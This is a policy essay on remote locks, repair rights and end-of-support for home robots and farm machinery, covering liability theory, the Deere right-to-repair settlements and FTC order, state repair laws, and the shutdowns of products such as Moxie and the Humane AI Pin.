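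The answer changes if *B* includes the users' losses. If the father's family pays a carer $90 a day while his robot is off, the lock costs them about 65 times as much as the harm it prevents. For a household that mainly uses the robot to fold laundry, avoiding the risk might justify a few days without it. Companies may have little reason to distinguish between these households, because a person whose wrist the robot breaks can sue for a large sum, while the father or his daughter may have agreed to the lock in a contract. Crootof's proposed duty to interfere only when it is reasonably safe would correct some of this imbalance.

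Fear of lawsuits therefore gives makers a reason to build the switch, keep it and use it early. It also gives them a reason to collect data, since they can't stop a dangerous robot they don't know about. A maker could avoid the problem by designing a robot it can't control after the sale, but it would still be liable for design faults and would lose the cheapest way to limit the damage.

### Calo's immunity for open robots

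Calo, then a legal scholar at Stanford, identified a similar problem in *Open Robotics* (2011), before home humanoids were on sale. His main concern was innovation rather than off switches. He called a robot closed if it has a set function, runs only the maker's software and doesn't let the customer alter its body, and open if it has none of these restrictions. He expected open robots to improve faster, as personal computers had, but thought liability would push companies towards closed ones.

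Lawsuits over closed robots are fairly simple. The maker of a Roomba vacuum designed both its hardware and its software, and could have foreseen that it might injure a pet's tail during normal cleaning. If the owner has rebuilt the Roomba to cross a busy road in a real-life version of the video game *Frogger*, the maker can blame the alteration.

The maker of an open robot loses that defence because it intended customers to alter the product. The injured person may also be unable to tell whether the hardware, the operating system or an app caused the accident, and a jury might make the richest company pay. Courts protected computer makers from such claims partly through the economic loss doctrine, which limits a disappointed buyer to the remedies in the contract. Calo writes that "you cannot sue Microsoft or Dell because Word froze", but the doctrine doesn't apply to physical injuries. He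 also points out that many early users of home robots would be elderly or disabled, and that juries would sympathise with them.

He proposed that Congress protect makers of open robots from lawsuits over what owners used their robots for, what third-party software they ran and how they altered the hardware. If a robot broke a neighbour's fence while running a third-party gardening program, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer would remain liable for injuries caused by its own software on an unaltered robot or by negligent design. In doubtful cases, the injured person would have to show that the problem was clearly related to the design.

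Calo based the immunity on two American laws. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post, and a 2005 law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over what people do with guns. He rejected a blanket immunity like the one Congress gave makers of small planes, because it would also protect companies that design robots carelessly. His proposal didn't cover companies that write robot software, and he suggested reconsidering the immunity once the industry had matured.

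The proposal would weaken one reason for keeping a switch, since a maker that isn't liable for a customer's gardening program has less need to monitor or block it. But Calo didn't make the immunity conditional on giving up remote control, so a company could allow other people's apps, claim the protection and still lock its customers' robots. If lawmakers adopt the idea, they should probably offer the immunity only to makers whose customers can refuse remote commands, because a maker that can stop a program would struggle to deny responsibility for it.

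A more basic objection is that injured people would often go without compensation. A visiting nurse hurt by a robot can't easily prove that its design was at fault when the logs are on the company's servers, and the owner may not be able to pay her. Calo recognised this and suggested insurance for owners, with premiums that depend on the robot's strength, mobility and use. He conceded that an owner might buy minimal cover and later add a dangerous part without telling the insurer. Even then, the nurse would be better off if the owner had insurance than if she could only sue an owner with no savings.

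The comparison with websites is also weak. Calo argued that robots need special treatment because they can injure people directly, but that is equally a reason not to copy a law about online posts. He accepted that researchers disagree about whether product liability makes products safer. If it doesn't, the immunity would do little to reduce safety, but injured people would still lose a source of compensation.

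The proposal is a poor fit for today's home robots. Neo's maker supplies the AI that moves it, so an accident during an ordinary chore would usually involve the maker's own software. Calo's first protection covers whatever use the owner chooses, "no matter how tame or mundane", but an owner who asks for a cup of tea doesn't choose how the robot carries the kettle. The immunity makes more sense for a robot like Unitree's R1 Edu, which buyers are expected to program.

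### The promise not to arm robots

Calo would have extended the immunity to robots that customers turn into weapons. He argued that people shouldn't be able to sue a robot's maker merely because someone could add a weapon to it or program it to use lethal force. Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including Agility and Unitree, accepted more responsibility in October 2022, when they promised in *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities* not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or help anyone else do it.

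The letter followed several incidents in which people publicised homemade attempts to arm robots. The companies said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They also asked governments to prohibit misuse, but said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

The letter doesn't specify any penalty for a company that breaks the promise. It doesn't mention remote disabling either, but a remote lock is an obvious candidate for the technical features the companies promise to explore. If somebody bolts a gun to a robot dog and posts the video, most people would want the maker to be able to disable the robot. But a maker can do this only if it keeps a switch on every robot it sells, including those of customers who have done nothing wrong. To find armed robots that nobody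 posts videos of, it would also have to watch through the robots' cameras or analyse how they move, which is more intrusive than anything Narayanan found in his vacuum.

Software on the robot could prevent some misuse without reporting to anyone. It might stop the robot from walking when the cameras recognise a gun, or when the weight on its back doesn't match an approved attachment. The software would make mistakes, and a determined owner might remove it, but it wouldn't let the maker see into every home. Reviewing customers before a sale is even less intrusive, but it can't catch a buyer who lies or later passes the robot on. This gives makers one of their better arguments for restricting resale.

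## Who may turn a machine back on: tractors and the right to repair

The lock that stopped the Melitopol harvesters in Chechnya hindered thieves, but Deere's software has also kept farmers from using machines they own, without anyone sending a command. In those cases, a fault stopped the machine, and only a dealer had the software to get it working again. A company that never switches off a tractor can still control how long it stays off, and during a harvest the wait may cause most of the farmer's losses.

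### A part in stock and a combine that won't run

A repair lock is a software restriction that keeps a machine from working after a fault or part replacement until someone clears it with an authorised tool. A modern tractor or combine has several small computers, called controllers. When a sensor gives an abnormal reading, a controller stores a fault code and may reduce the engine's power or stop the engine. A mechanic reads the code, finds the bad part and fits a new one. That would finish the job on an older machine, but on a newer one the part may not work until someone connects a laptop, installs matching software on the controller and clears the code. If only dealers have that software, the farmer has to wait for a dealer.

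Jared Wilson, who grows corn and soybeans on about 3,100 acres in Missouri, lost the use of his Deere combine in November 2022. *Objection to Final Approval of Proposed Settlement*, by his lawyers (Musharbash, Larsen and Showalter, 2026), describes what happened. A dealer's technician first blamed a sensor and then said the combine needed a new controller, but the problem was a valve that recirculates exhaust gas. The dealer had the valve in stock from the first day, but Wilson couldn't install it himself because the controller needed new software to accept it. He waited four days. In the dry weather his soybean pods popped open, and he lost nearly $30,000 of crops.

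The two wrong diagnoses took up some of that time, and an independent mechanic could have made them too. The lawyers' account doesn't separate that delay from the wait for software. But even a mechanic who found the bad valve on the first afternoon would have needed the dealer to finish the repair.

Waiting for repairs seems to cost farmers more than inflated repair bills do. Musharbash and colleagues cite an estimate by the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) that restrictions on repairing large farm machines cost farmers $4.2 billion a year. Lost harvests make up $3 billion of that, and higher labour costs make up the other $1.2 billion. Because PIRG campaigns for repair rights, its totals deserve some caution, but the proportions fit Wilson's case.

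### Two lawsuits over the same software

Farmers brought a class action against Deere in 2022. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several states sued the company in January 2025, alleging that it makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its machines and illegally monopolised repairs by giving the full version only to its dealers. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), Ferguson recalls that he voted against suing, partly because the lawsuit interrupted settlement talks.

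Both cases rested on competition law rather than on a general right of owners to restart their own property. To win, the plaintiffs had to show that repairs to a single brand of machine can be a separate market. The Supreme Court accepted that idea in a 1992 case about Kodak copiers, but even the farmers' lawyers called such lawsuits rare. A family with a locked robot would have to show the same thing, and the maker could reply that they should have bought another brand.

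Deere settled the class action first. The agreement, which John Deere (2026) announced on April 6, 2026, gives customers access to the company's repair tools and provides $99 million for people who paid Deere or its dealers to repair large farm machines since January 10, 2018. Four days later, Iain Johnston, the federal judge in both cases, asked whether the agreement had made the government's lawsuit pointless, according to Koenig (2026) in *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal*.

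Wilson, a lead plaintiff, opposed the settlement, and the farmers' lawyers removed him as a class representative. Musharbash and colleagues calculate that fees and costs could reduce the $99 million to between $48 million and $79 million. Divided among 200,000 farmers, that is $240 to $395 each.

The widely repeated $395 is therefore the top of the range, but the range is probably too low because it assumes that nearly everyone eligible files a valid claim, which seldom happens in class actions. If a quarter did, the average payment would be $960 to $1,580. The farmers' lawyers also point out that $99 million is 26% to 53% of what their expert thinks customers overpaid for labour. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that such settlements typically recover 5% to 15%.

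Wilson's objection is more convincing on lost crops. The settlement bases payments on hours of repair labour and pays nothing for harvests that farmers lost while they waited, yet his lawyers say it would also end claims for those losses. Even $1,580 is about 5% of what he lost in four days.

On July 8, 2026, the FTC and five states also settled with Deere. The company didn't admit wrongdoing. It will pay the states $1 million for their costs, but farmers get no money from this agreement. *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reports questions about why the government didn't go to trial. Repair campaigners were mostly pleased. Nathan Proctor of PIRG called the terms "much better" than the class action's, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*.

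That difference narrowed in August, when the court accepted an amendment under which both agreements cover the same repair tools, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

Neither settlement is final. Johnston has given the class settlement only preliminary approval, and he will hold a hearing on January 19, 2027, to decide whether it is fair. In early December Wilson asked him to suspend the deadlines for filing claims. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wilson had checked the records of 13 farms and found missing invoices, duplicates and repairs listed under farmers who had already sold the machine. DTN Progressive Farmer's *Judge Denies Farm Challenge to $99M John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026) reports that Johnston refused the request.

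The government's settlement is a court order that has legal force only once Johnston signs it. He doesn't appear to have signed it by early December. Deere has promised to comply while it waits, but the order's ten-year term won't begin until he signs.

### What Deere has to hand over

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to give owners and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers, on "fair and reasonable terms". Appendix A lists 27 things those tools must be able to do, several of which determine who can put a stopped machine back to work.

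| Item | What an owner or independent mechanic can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (e) | Run tests to confirm that a repair worked | Later for some engines from an unnamed supplier, which must approve |
| (f) | Disable and reset any electronic lock, immobiliser or security function | Only to allow diagnosis, maintenance or repair |
| (k) | Install software on existing and new controllers | Later for the same supplier's engines |
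| (z) | Return a machine to full power after an emissions shutdown | Only in connection with a repair |
| (aa) | Reprogram and diagnose offline | By December 31, 2026 |

Item (f) is the broadest because it covers any lock that interferes with a repair, whatever the lock was for. It wouldn't help a farmer whose lender has locked his tractor over a missed payment, since the tractor isn't broken.

Item (z) deals with what farmers call limp mode. Newer diesel farm machines have equipment that cleans the exhaust. If the equipment fails, or a bad sensor makes it look as if it has, the software cuts the engine's power so much that the machine can do little work. Under the order, farmers who have fixed the problem can restore full power themselves.

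Offline repair matters because many fields have poor mobile coverage. It also lets mechanics who already have the software make repairs during an outage at Deere.

People who lease their machines count as owners, so a farmer can get the tools for a leased tractor. Deere may require an independent mechanic to have the owner's consent before working on a particular machine. Consent can be implied, for example when the owner leaves a tractor at the mechanic's workshop, and Deere can't make it unreasonably hard to obtain.

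### What the order leaves with Deere

Deere can still build repair locks, as long as it gives others the means to clear them. It also chooses when to release new tools, but once more than 50% of its American dealer locations have a tool, owners and independent mechanics must be able to get it too. Ferguson explains that a tool in use at that many dealers is past the experimental stage and likely to affect competition.

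Musharbash and colleagues criticise the same threshold in the class settlement. Deere could release an important tool to 45% of its dealers and stop there, and a tool for a crop grown in only a few states might never reach half of them. The order also requires Deere to report new tools only after they pass 50%, so the FTC might not learn of a tool that stays just below that level. The FTC can ask for extra reports, but would first need a reason for suspicion.

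A high price can also keep farmers from using a repair tool. The cable and adapter that connect a Deere machine to the repair software cost $1,100 and were out of stock in June 2026, according to Musharbash and colleagues. The order requires Deere to consider whether farmers can afford its tools, which was not on the class settlement's original list of factors. Few farmers use the software so far. Tsai quotes a *Wired* report that it had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch.

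Deere had already promised in 2018, through trade associations, to provide tools for basic repairs by 2021. In 2023 it signed a memorandum on repair with the American Farm Bureau Federation, which agreed in return to discourage its state branches from supporting repair laws. 404 Media reports that the tools in such agreements were often unavailable, overpriced or worse than the dealers' own, and that there was little anyone could do about it. Under the new order, Deere must report every 60 days while it releases the tools and once a year after that. If it violates the order, a court could hold it in contempt.

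An individual farmer can't sue under the order, though. He can complain to Deere or the FTC, but an investigation is likely to take longer than he can put off work on his soybeans. The guarantee is also shorter than the life of many tractors. If Johnston signs the order at the start of 2027, it will expire at the start of 2037, and someone who buys a tractor in 2035 will have about two years of guaranteed access.

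### State repair laws

A statute can cover every manufacturer and doesn't have to expire after ten years. Lawmakers in 16 states introduced repair bills in 2026, according to RFD-TV's *Deere & Co. Reaches $99 Million “Right to Repair” Settlement*. The laws already in force differ widely in how they treat locks.

| State | Products covered | In force since | Rule on locks and security |
|---|---|---|---|
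| Colorado | Farm equipment | January 2024 | Makers must supply what is needed to disable and reset security locks for a repair, but nobody may permanently turn off safety warnings |
| New York | Many electronic devices, but not farm equipment or home appliances | December 2023 | Makers don't have to supply passwords or other means of overriding security features |
| California | Many electronics and appliances | July 2024 | Makers don't have to supply tools that override an owner's anti-theft settings without the owner's permission |
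| Oregon | Consumer electronics, but not farm equipment | January 2025 | Makers may not use software to stop a working replacement part from functioning |

Washington and Texas also have laws on consumer electronics that took effect during 2026. Colorado has a separate one as well.

New York's exception is the most worrying for someone with a locked robot, because a maker can describe almost any repair lock as a security feature. California's test is whether the owner set the lock and agreed to remove it. This is better because it protects a phone's owner from thieves without also protecting locks that makers install for their own benefit.

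It is unclear whether these consumer laws cover home robots. A maker in New York could try to avoid them by arguing that a humanoid that folds laundry is a home appliance, and makers in Europe may use the same argument to avoid the machinery rules.

### Breaking the lock yourself

An owner who can't get the official tool may want to break the lock. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 federal law, generally forbids breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. The software in tractors and robots is copyrighted, so the law also affects farm repairs.

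Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. Tractors have had an exemption for repair since 2015. Another exemption, adopted in 2021 and renewed in 2024, covers diagnosing, maintaining and repairing devices designed mainly for consumers, which should include home robots. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

The exemptions allow people to break a lock but not to sell or give away tools made for that purpose. The daughter could legally bypass a repair lock on her father's robot if she could write the software herself, as Narayanan did for his vacuum. A company that sold her the same software would risk breaking the law. The exemptions are of little use to someone who can't program, which is why the Deere order and the state laws focus on making manufacturers share their own tools.

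### Could the same tool help a thief?

Manufacturers object that software used to clear a lock after a repair will often also clear it when nothing has been repaired. A farmer in a hurry could reset limp mode every morning instead of fixing the exhaust, and his neighbours would breathe the pollution. Someone could also clear the fault warning for the switch that stops a machine's blades when the driver leaves the seat, without repairing the switch. A thief could reset the immobiliser and drive the tractor away.

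Dealers have had such tools for years, so the dispute is over how many other people should have them. Each additional user adds some risk, but dealership employees aren't necessarily careful or honest either. Restricting the official tools also drives people to worse ones. Farmers have resorted to hacking their machines' software to get them running, according to a report Tsai quotes, and a hacked program may leave out the tests that show whether a repair worked.

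Logins make theft harder. The first item in Appendix A is a secure check of who the user is and whether they may see a particular machine's details. A thief would have to obtain a suitable login, and using it could leave a record. Offline mode weakens this protection, because the laptop can't check Deere's servers for a recent theft report. Deere could reduce this risk by issuing offline permissions that cover only named machines and expire after a few weeks, though the order doesn't specify whether it may.

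The objection about disabled safeguards is harder to answer. The order restores full power only in connection with a repair, and Colorado forbids permanent changes to safety warnings, but nobody inspects most farms to see whether owners obey. It would be safer for the neighbours and the driver if the machine tested itself instead of checking where the mechanic works. The lock should open if the exhaust readings are normal or the seat switch works, and stay closed otherwise, even if a dealer did the repair. A faulty sensor could still give the wrong result.

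### Restarting a robot that has hurt someone

Suppose the father's robot tries to hand a cup to a visiting nurse but grips her wrist and breaks it. The robot halts, and its firmware locks it until someone certifies that it is safe. The daughter wants it working again soon because a carer costs her $90 a day. The nurse is due back next week.

The robot's maker has the logs, designed the hand, and knows whether other robots have done the same thing, so it seems the natural choice to certify the robot. But the nurse may be about to sue the maker, and fear of a second lawsuit could lead it to keep the lock on longer than the danger justifies. The maker could also decide too quickly that the father caused the accident, since a design defect might mean recalling thousands of robots. The daughter has a conflict of interest too, because she benefits from the restart and the nurse bears much of the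 risk.

What went wrong with the robot determines who can judge whether it is safe. If a force sensor in the hand failed, the problem may be limited to this robot. A technician can replace the sensor, run the maker's grip test and measure how hard the fingers close. An independent technician could do that just as well as the maker's own staff, and rules like those in Appendix A would work well in that case.

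If the AI mistook a wrist for a cup, every robot running the same software may do it, and a technician can't rule that out by testing one hand. If the robot passed him a cup 1,000 times without a mistake, he could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. At that rate, a robot that hands over 50 objects a day could injure somebody about once a week. Only the maker can correct the software and test it on enough robots, but it shouldn't be the only one to judge whether the correction works. An independent laboratory or a regulator could check the results. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which handled Samsung's phone recall, is the obvious American candidate, but it doesn't normally certify that products are safe to use.

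Therefore, no single party should be able to restart a robot after a serious injury. An independent technician could certify the hardware, and the maker could certify the software with an outside check. The daughter should then decide whether she still wants the robot in her father's home.

The nurse needs some say as well, as workers have under American workplace rules. Before a worker reaches into a machine, he puts his own padlock on its power switch, and normally only he may remove it. Letting the nurse keep the father's robot off for months would be unreasonable, but she should be told that it is running again and what has changed, and be able to insist that it stays off while she is in the flat.

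A repair after an injury can also destroy evidence. Clearing a fault code is usually harmless on a tractor, but this robot's fault code and old software may be the nurse's only proof of what happened. The technician should save a copy of both outside the maker's control before changing anything.

The father can't wait indefinitely. The robot could go back to calling for help and reminding him about his medicine almost at once, with its arms and legs still locked. The maker should have perhaps a week to release the robot fully or give a specific reason for keeping it locked. If the maker doesn't answer by then, and the technician has traced the injury to a hardware fault and fixed it, his certificate should be enough to unlock the robot. If the fault is in the software, a missed deadline doesn't make the robot safe, so the daughter should get a replacement or a refund.

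## Devices that stop working when the company ends support

A manufacturer that has gone out of business can't correct its robot's software, replace the robot or refund the price. Its closure may also leave all its other customers with robots that no longer work. Samsung had to write and send an update to disable its recalled phones, but a bankrupt company can disable its products without sending a command, by not paying for its servers.

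### What fails when the servers close

The account login is often the first thing to fail. An app usually proves who its user is with a token, a digital pass that expires after hours or weeks, and it can't get a new one once the login server is gone. People who are already signed in may notice nothing until their token expires, but anyone who has just reset the device or bought it second-hand can't log in.

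When a company shuts down its servers, voice and AI functions that run on them stop working immediately. The app may fail too, because many apps send each command through those servers even when the phone and the device are in the same room. An app that reaches the device directly over the home Wi-Fi can keep working for years, until an update to the phone's operating system breaks it. Security updates also end, which is easy to miss because losing them doesn't immediately change how the device works.

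Some products lose all their functions when support ends. Gigaset, a German phone maker, closed the servers for its smart home devices in 2024 and left them "completely inert", according to Voronova (2024) in *A Giga-Sunset For Gigaset IoT Devices*. This can happen if a device needs a response from a server before it starts, or if its decision-making software runs on a server instead of on the device. The father's robot would still do the chores its on-board software handles, unless its firmware required it to check in with a server.

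A company may keep its servers running after it declares a product "end of life". *Media Streaming Giant Roku Exits the Smart Home Market* reports that Roku used the term when it stopped selling smart home devices, but promised that support and services would continue for now.

### Ten years of closures

| Device | Price | Time on sale | Notice | Refund | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
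| Revolv smart home hub, closed 2016 | $299 | About a year | About three months | Full, after complaints | Nothing |
| Jibo social robot, closure announced 2019 | $899 | About a year | A spoken message with no date | None announced | Little beyond the body |
| Moxie children's robot, closure announced 2024 | $799 | About four years | "Days", which became about eight weeks | Only for purchases in the last 30 days | Conversation, for owners who set up their own server |
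| Humane AI Pin, closed 2025 | $699, later $499, plus $24 a month | Ten months | Ten days | Only for recent purchases | Minor functions such as checking the battery |
| Belkin's Wemo plugs and switches, closed 2026 | Around $25 for a plug | More than ten years for the range | Over six months | Partial, if still under warranty | Manual buttons, and control through Apple's HomeKit if set up in time |

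Revolv's customers got the best refunds because Nest, the company behind the closure, had plenty of money. Nest, which belonged to Google's parent company, had bought Revolv in 2014 and stopped selling its hub. Revolv had promised buyers a lifetime subscription. FTC staff investigated the closure and thought customers wouldn't reasonably have expected the hubs to become useless. They took no action, partly because there were few hubs and Nest was giving full refunds.

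Humane's customers did much worse, even though HP paid $116 million for most of the company's assets. HP didn't take over Humane's pins, which were AI assistants that people clipped to their clothes. Someone who bought a pin for $699 at launch could use it for less than eleven months, which works out to about $66 a month before the subscription. A failing company can have valuable assets and still leave its customers with nothing, because the buyer can choose which obligations to take on.

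A company that buys a failed device maker can also keep the servers running and charge customers for them. The Norwegian company Futurehome went bankrupt in 2025, after selling its smart home hub to 38,000 households for a one-time fee. Those households then had to pay $117 a year for features that had been free, according to Rojas (2026) in *A smart home hub sold once for a flat fee*. If every household paid, the fee would bring in about $4.4 million a year. Paying for a working hub is better than having one that doesn't work, but customers who had already wired their homes around it could not easily refuse.

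Belkin, which is still in business, chose to shut down Wemo. *5 Dead Smart Home Gadgets That We Still Miss* (Luis, 2026) includes the Wemo plugs, but those that people had linked to HomeKit kept working because HomeKit reaches them over the home network. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a PIRG estimate that the loss of software support and cloud connections has created at least 130 million pounds of electronic waste since 2014.

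### Moxie's last weeks

Moxie was a companion robot the size of a small dog, made by the California company Embodied to help children practise social and emotional skills. Some of its users were autistic. In 2022 it cost $1,000 plus a $39 subscription, according to *An eerily human-like robot called Moxie is helping kids’ mental health* (Khan, 2022), which also describes an adult owner who depended on it.

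The Moxie robot could recognise speech and faces, but it needed a language model in the cloud to hold a conversation. OpenAI supplied that model, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*. Embodied paid for the AI, as DeGeurin (2024) explains in *‘I love you… goodbye’*, so Moxie would lose its main function when the company could no longer pay.

In early December 2024, Embodied told customers that "a critical funding round fell through" and that it was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie robot to stop working, probably within days. Embodied offered refunds only to people who had bought one in the previous 30 days, according to Latin Times (2024).

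Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Aftermath describes videos in which children and adults cried and asked Moxie what would happen next. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* quotes a father's post saying that to a child it "feels like a death of a family member". DeGeurin reports that some parents offered to pay higher fees or buy the company.

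The people who post such videos are probably the most upset, so the videos don't show how a typical child reacted. But a refund wouldn't have helped the children in them much. AppleInsider's writer, whose son is autistic, complained that Moxie had no standby mode with limited functions and argued that AI should run on the device. A robot designed around 2020 probably couldn't have held a good conversation using only its own chips, but it could have stored some stories and games.

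Embodied then did more than most failing companies. It announced OpenMoxie, a program owners could run on their own computers in place of its servers, and promised to release the code and documentation, according to Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release 'Moxie' Robots*. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, owners had to connect the robot to Wi-Fi, install a final update, which could take an hour, and set up the program on a home computer. The servers would close by January 30, 2025, and any robot without both the update and OpenMoxie would stop working. A family that wasn't using its Moxie that month may have missed its only chance to keep the robot working.

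Embodied no longer had customer support, so it referred people with questions to a Reddit group. OpenMoxie still depends on the cloud in its standard setup, which uses OpenAI's models through an account that the parent opens and pays for. Nobody seems to have counted how many Moxies still work.

A new company, Moxie Robots, has acquired the rights to the robot but takes no responsibility for Embodied's agreements with customers. It tells parents that it received none of their data, so the robot "will NOT remember your child". Most parents would rather not have a stranger buy recordings of their child's conversations, but some would have liked the robot to remember their child. Embodied could have satisfied both groups by giving each family a copy of its own data to keep or load into a revived robot.

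### How rarely makers disclose an end date

Buyers can seldom find out how long a company intends to support its product. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), FTC staff checked 184 connected products in 64 categories, including robot vacuums, hearing aids and medical alert systems. They found no support period or end date on 163 of the product pages (88.6%). They also searched Google and found no answer for 124 products (67.4%). Using both methods, they found an answer for 64 products, leaving about 65% without one.

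Staff spent no more than three minutes on each search and didn't open linked manuals or warranties. Their figures therefore measure what an ordinary shopper would find, and some makers had put the information elsewhere. The sample also came largely from lists of recommended products, so little-known brands may do worse. Stated support periods weren't always reliable. One maker promised "lifetime" support on a product page, but another page on its site showed that security updates had stopped in 2021.

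The FTC staff wrote that a maker might break the law on written warranties, or commit a deceptive or unfair practice, by not saying how long it will support a device. This warning doesn't create a duty to disclose.

### Bills in America and rules in Europe

As of early December 2026, no American state seems to have passed a law on support periods for connected products. Several bills drew on the *Model Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025), which Consumer Reports wrote with PIRG and two other groups. The EU has a binding law, but its main requirements don't apply until December 11, 2027.

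| Measure | Support period | Warning before support ends | If the maker is insolvent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 898 | Must match reasonable consumer expectations | Six months | The maker may shorten the period | Effectively dead since August 2026 |
| New York's A10132B | Must match reasonable consumer expectations | Six months | No exception | In a Senate committee when the session ended in June 2026 |
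| Massachusetts' S.3190 | The maker chooses and discloses it | Six months | No exception | In a Senate committee since July 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | At least five years of security support, unless people will use the product for less time | End date at the time of purchase | The maker must warn authorities and, as far as possible, users before it closes | Main duties from December 2027 |

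A California bill would have required at least five years of support, according to the April analysis in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 898* (2026). The June text in GovBuddy's *SB 898* (2026) replaced that fixed minimum with a test based on the product's nature, price and advertising and on how long similar products are supported. The bill passed the Senate, but an Assembly committee held it on August 13. Bills that didn't advance that week are "effectively dead", according to the *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the association of California's counties.

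The New York State Assembly's *Connected consumer product end of life disclosure act* (2026) would also have stopped makers from selling a product during the last year of its promised support. This would protect people from buying a discounted robot a month before its servers close. The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee in June, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A10132B* (2026), and the Senate's last session day of 2026 was June 4. That day, the Senate passed a bill requiring repair scores on electronics, Lane (2026) reports in *NY sends repairability labeling bill to governor*, but a good repair score wouldn't keep a product's servers running.

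The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026) is the most generous to people who lose money. They could sue for the cost of a substitute and for lost wages. If the father's daughter missed work to look after him because the maker had broken its promise, she could claim her lost wages too. But the bill sets no minimum support period. As in New York's bill, a maker would have to stop selling a product at least a year before its support ended, so someone who bought a robot on the last day of sales might get only one year of support.

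The Cyber Resilience Act sets a minimum only for security. Makers must fix vulnerabilities during the support period and must normally keep each security update available for at least ten years. The Act doesn't require a company to keep a robot's conversation or chore planning running for five years.

European consumer sales law covers those functions better. Since 2022, sellers have had to make sure customers get the updates a connected product needs to keep working as promised. If the price includes a continuous digital service, the seller is responsible for that service for two years or the length of the contract, whichever is longer. Customers can ask for a repair or replacement and, if that fails, for some or all of their money back.

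The duty falls on the seller rather than the manufacturer, which matters if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. If a European family bought a robot from a large shop and the maker failed 18 months later, the family could still claim against the shop. A family that had ordered directly from the maker, as 1X's customers do, would have to claim against the failed company.

### Which remedies survive a bankruptcy?

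A minimum support period works well against a company like Nest or Belkin, which can afford to keep its promise, but much less well against one like Embodied. In an American bankruptcy, the company can usually abandon contracts it hasn't finished performing, leaving its customers with a damages claim that may pay little. SB 898 allowed for this by letting an insolvent maker shorten the period. Requiring six months' notice has the same weakness, because somebody has to pay for the servers during those months. Lawmakers could require makers to keep that money in a separate trust account.

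Refunds also depend on the company having money left after it pays lenders with security over its assets. American law gives some priority to consumers who paid deposits, up to $3,800 each, but only for goods or services they never received. This priority helps someone waiting for a pre-ordered robot more than someone whose robot has stopped working.

Insurance could cover the refunds, as it often does for package holidays in Europe, where organisers must protect customers' money in case the organiser becomes insolvent. Suppose a $20,000 robot loses its value evenly over five years, so the average refund is $10,000. If one maker in 20 fails each year, insurance would cost about $500 per robot a year before the insurer's expenses. That is expensive, and young companies, whose customers most need the protection, would pay more.

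A year after buying the robot, the daughter would still owe about $16,800 on her loan. If the seller arranged the loan, a federal rule generally lets her use her claims against the seller as a defence against the lender. If she found the bank herself, she would probably have to keep repaying the loan after the robot stops working.

Escrow reduces the risk that a bankruptcy will tie up the software. The maker deposits its code with an independent agent, who releases it if a specified event occurs. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* recommends escrow for robots, along with clear disclosure of what depends on the cloud. The contract should call for release when the servers close, because American courts often refuse to enforce terms triggered solely by a bankruptcy filing. Creditors may still fight the release, since the code may be one of the few things they can sell.

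Code in escrow can be useless if it is two years old or nobody can get it to run, so the escrow agent should regularly try to build the system from the deposit. Someone also has to run that system. The father can't, and a volunteer group might take months to organise a service for him.

Owners may be unable to install replacement software after a company closes, because a robot normally accepts only software that carries its maker's digital signature, and the signing key could disappear with the company. Publishing the key would let owners install their own software, but it would also let an attacker sign a harmful update that every unit would accept. A safer design would let the robot accept a new key from someone who presses a button on its body and enters the owner's passcode. The maker would have to build this in before it got into trouble.

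A required local mode is the best protection because it needs nothing from the company once the company has failed. Before a robot went on sale, a testing laboratory could disconnect it for 30 days and check that it still did the tasks its maker advertised as care. The robot would also have to keep working after a factory reset during that time, since otherwise an accidental reset could leave it useless.

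The main obstacle is computing power, but it is becoming less of one. *Building FOFOCA* (Bastos, 2026) presents an open-source household robot built around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its language model runs on a local server, so it doesn't need the cloud. The design doesn't show that a local model can safely lift a person. But the AI that controls Neo's movements already runs on the robot, so a maker could reasonably promise that a robot's physical skills will keep working after its servers shut down. The father might have to choose tasks from a list instead of chatting, but he would surely prefer that to losing the robot's help with meals.

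### Are abandoned robots too dangerous to leave on?

Makers can object that a connected robot without security updates is a hazard and should stop working. Supporters of disclosure laws largely agree that it is a hazard. Consumer Reports' *The Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Law* (2025) calls unsupported devices "zombies" and warns that governments and criminals have taken them over to launch attacks on others. A hijacked robot is more dangerous than a hijacked router because it could fall on someone.

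Closing the servers doesn't remove this danger, because the device may stay connected to the internet with its old flaws even if its owner can no longer use it. A local mode can be safer because it lets the robot work with its internet connection off. An attacker would then need to get onto the home network or come within radio range. WeLiveSecurity's *My IoT devices are no longer supported*, from the security company ESET, also describes unmanaged old devices as a risk. New York's bill would have required the final notice to explain how to disconnect the product.

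This reply works less well for a robot like Moxie, which still needs the internet to reach a language model. With OpenMoxie, unsupported software controls a camera and microphone in a child's room, and Embodied gave no guarantee that the software was secure. Not every family will accept that risk. The maker should turn off remote access in its last update and let owners turn on only the connections they need. If the maker knows of a flaw that could injure someone and can't fix it, it should disable the dangerous function and leave the rest working.

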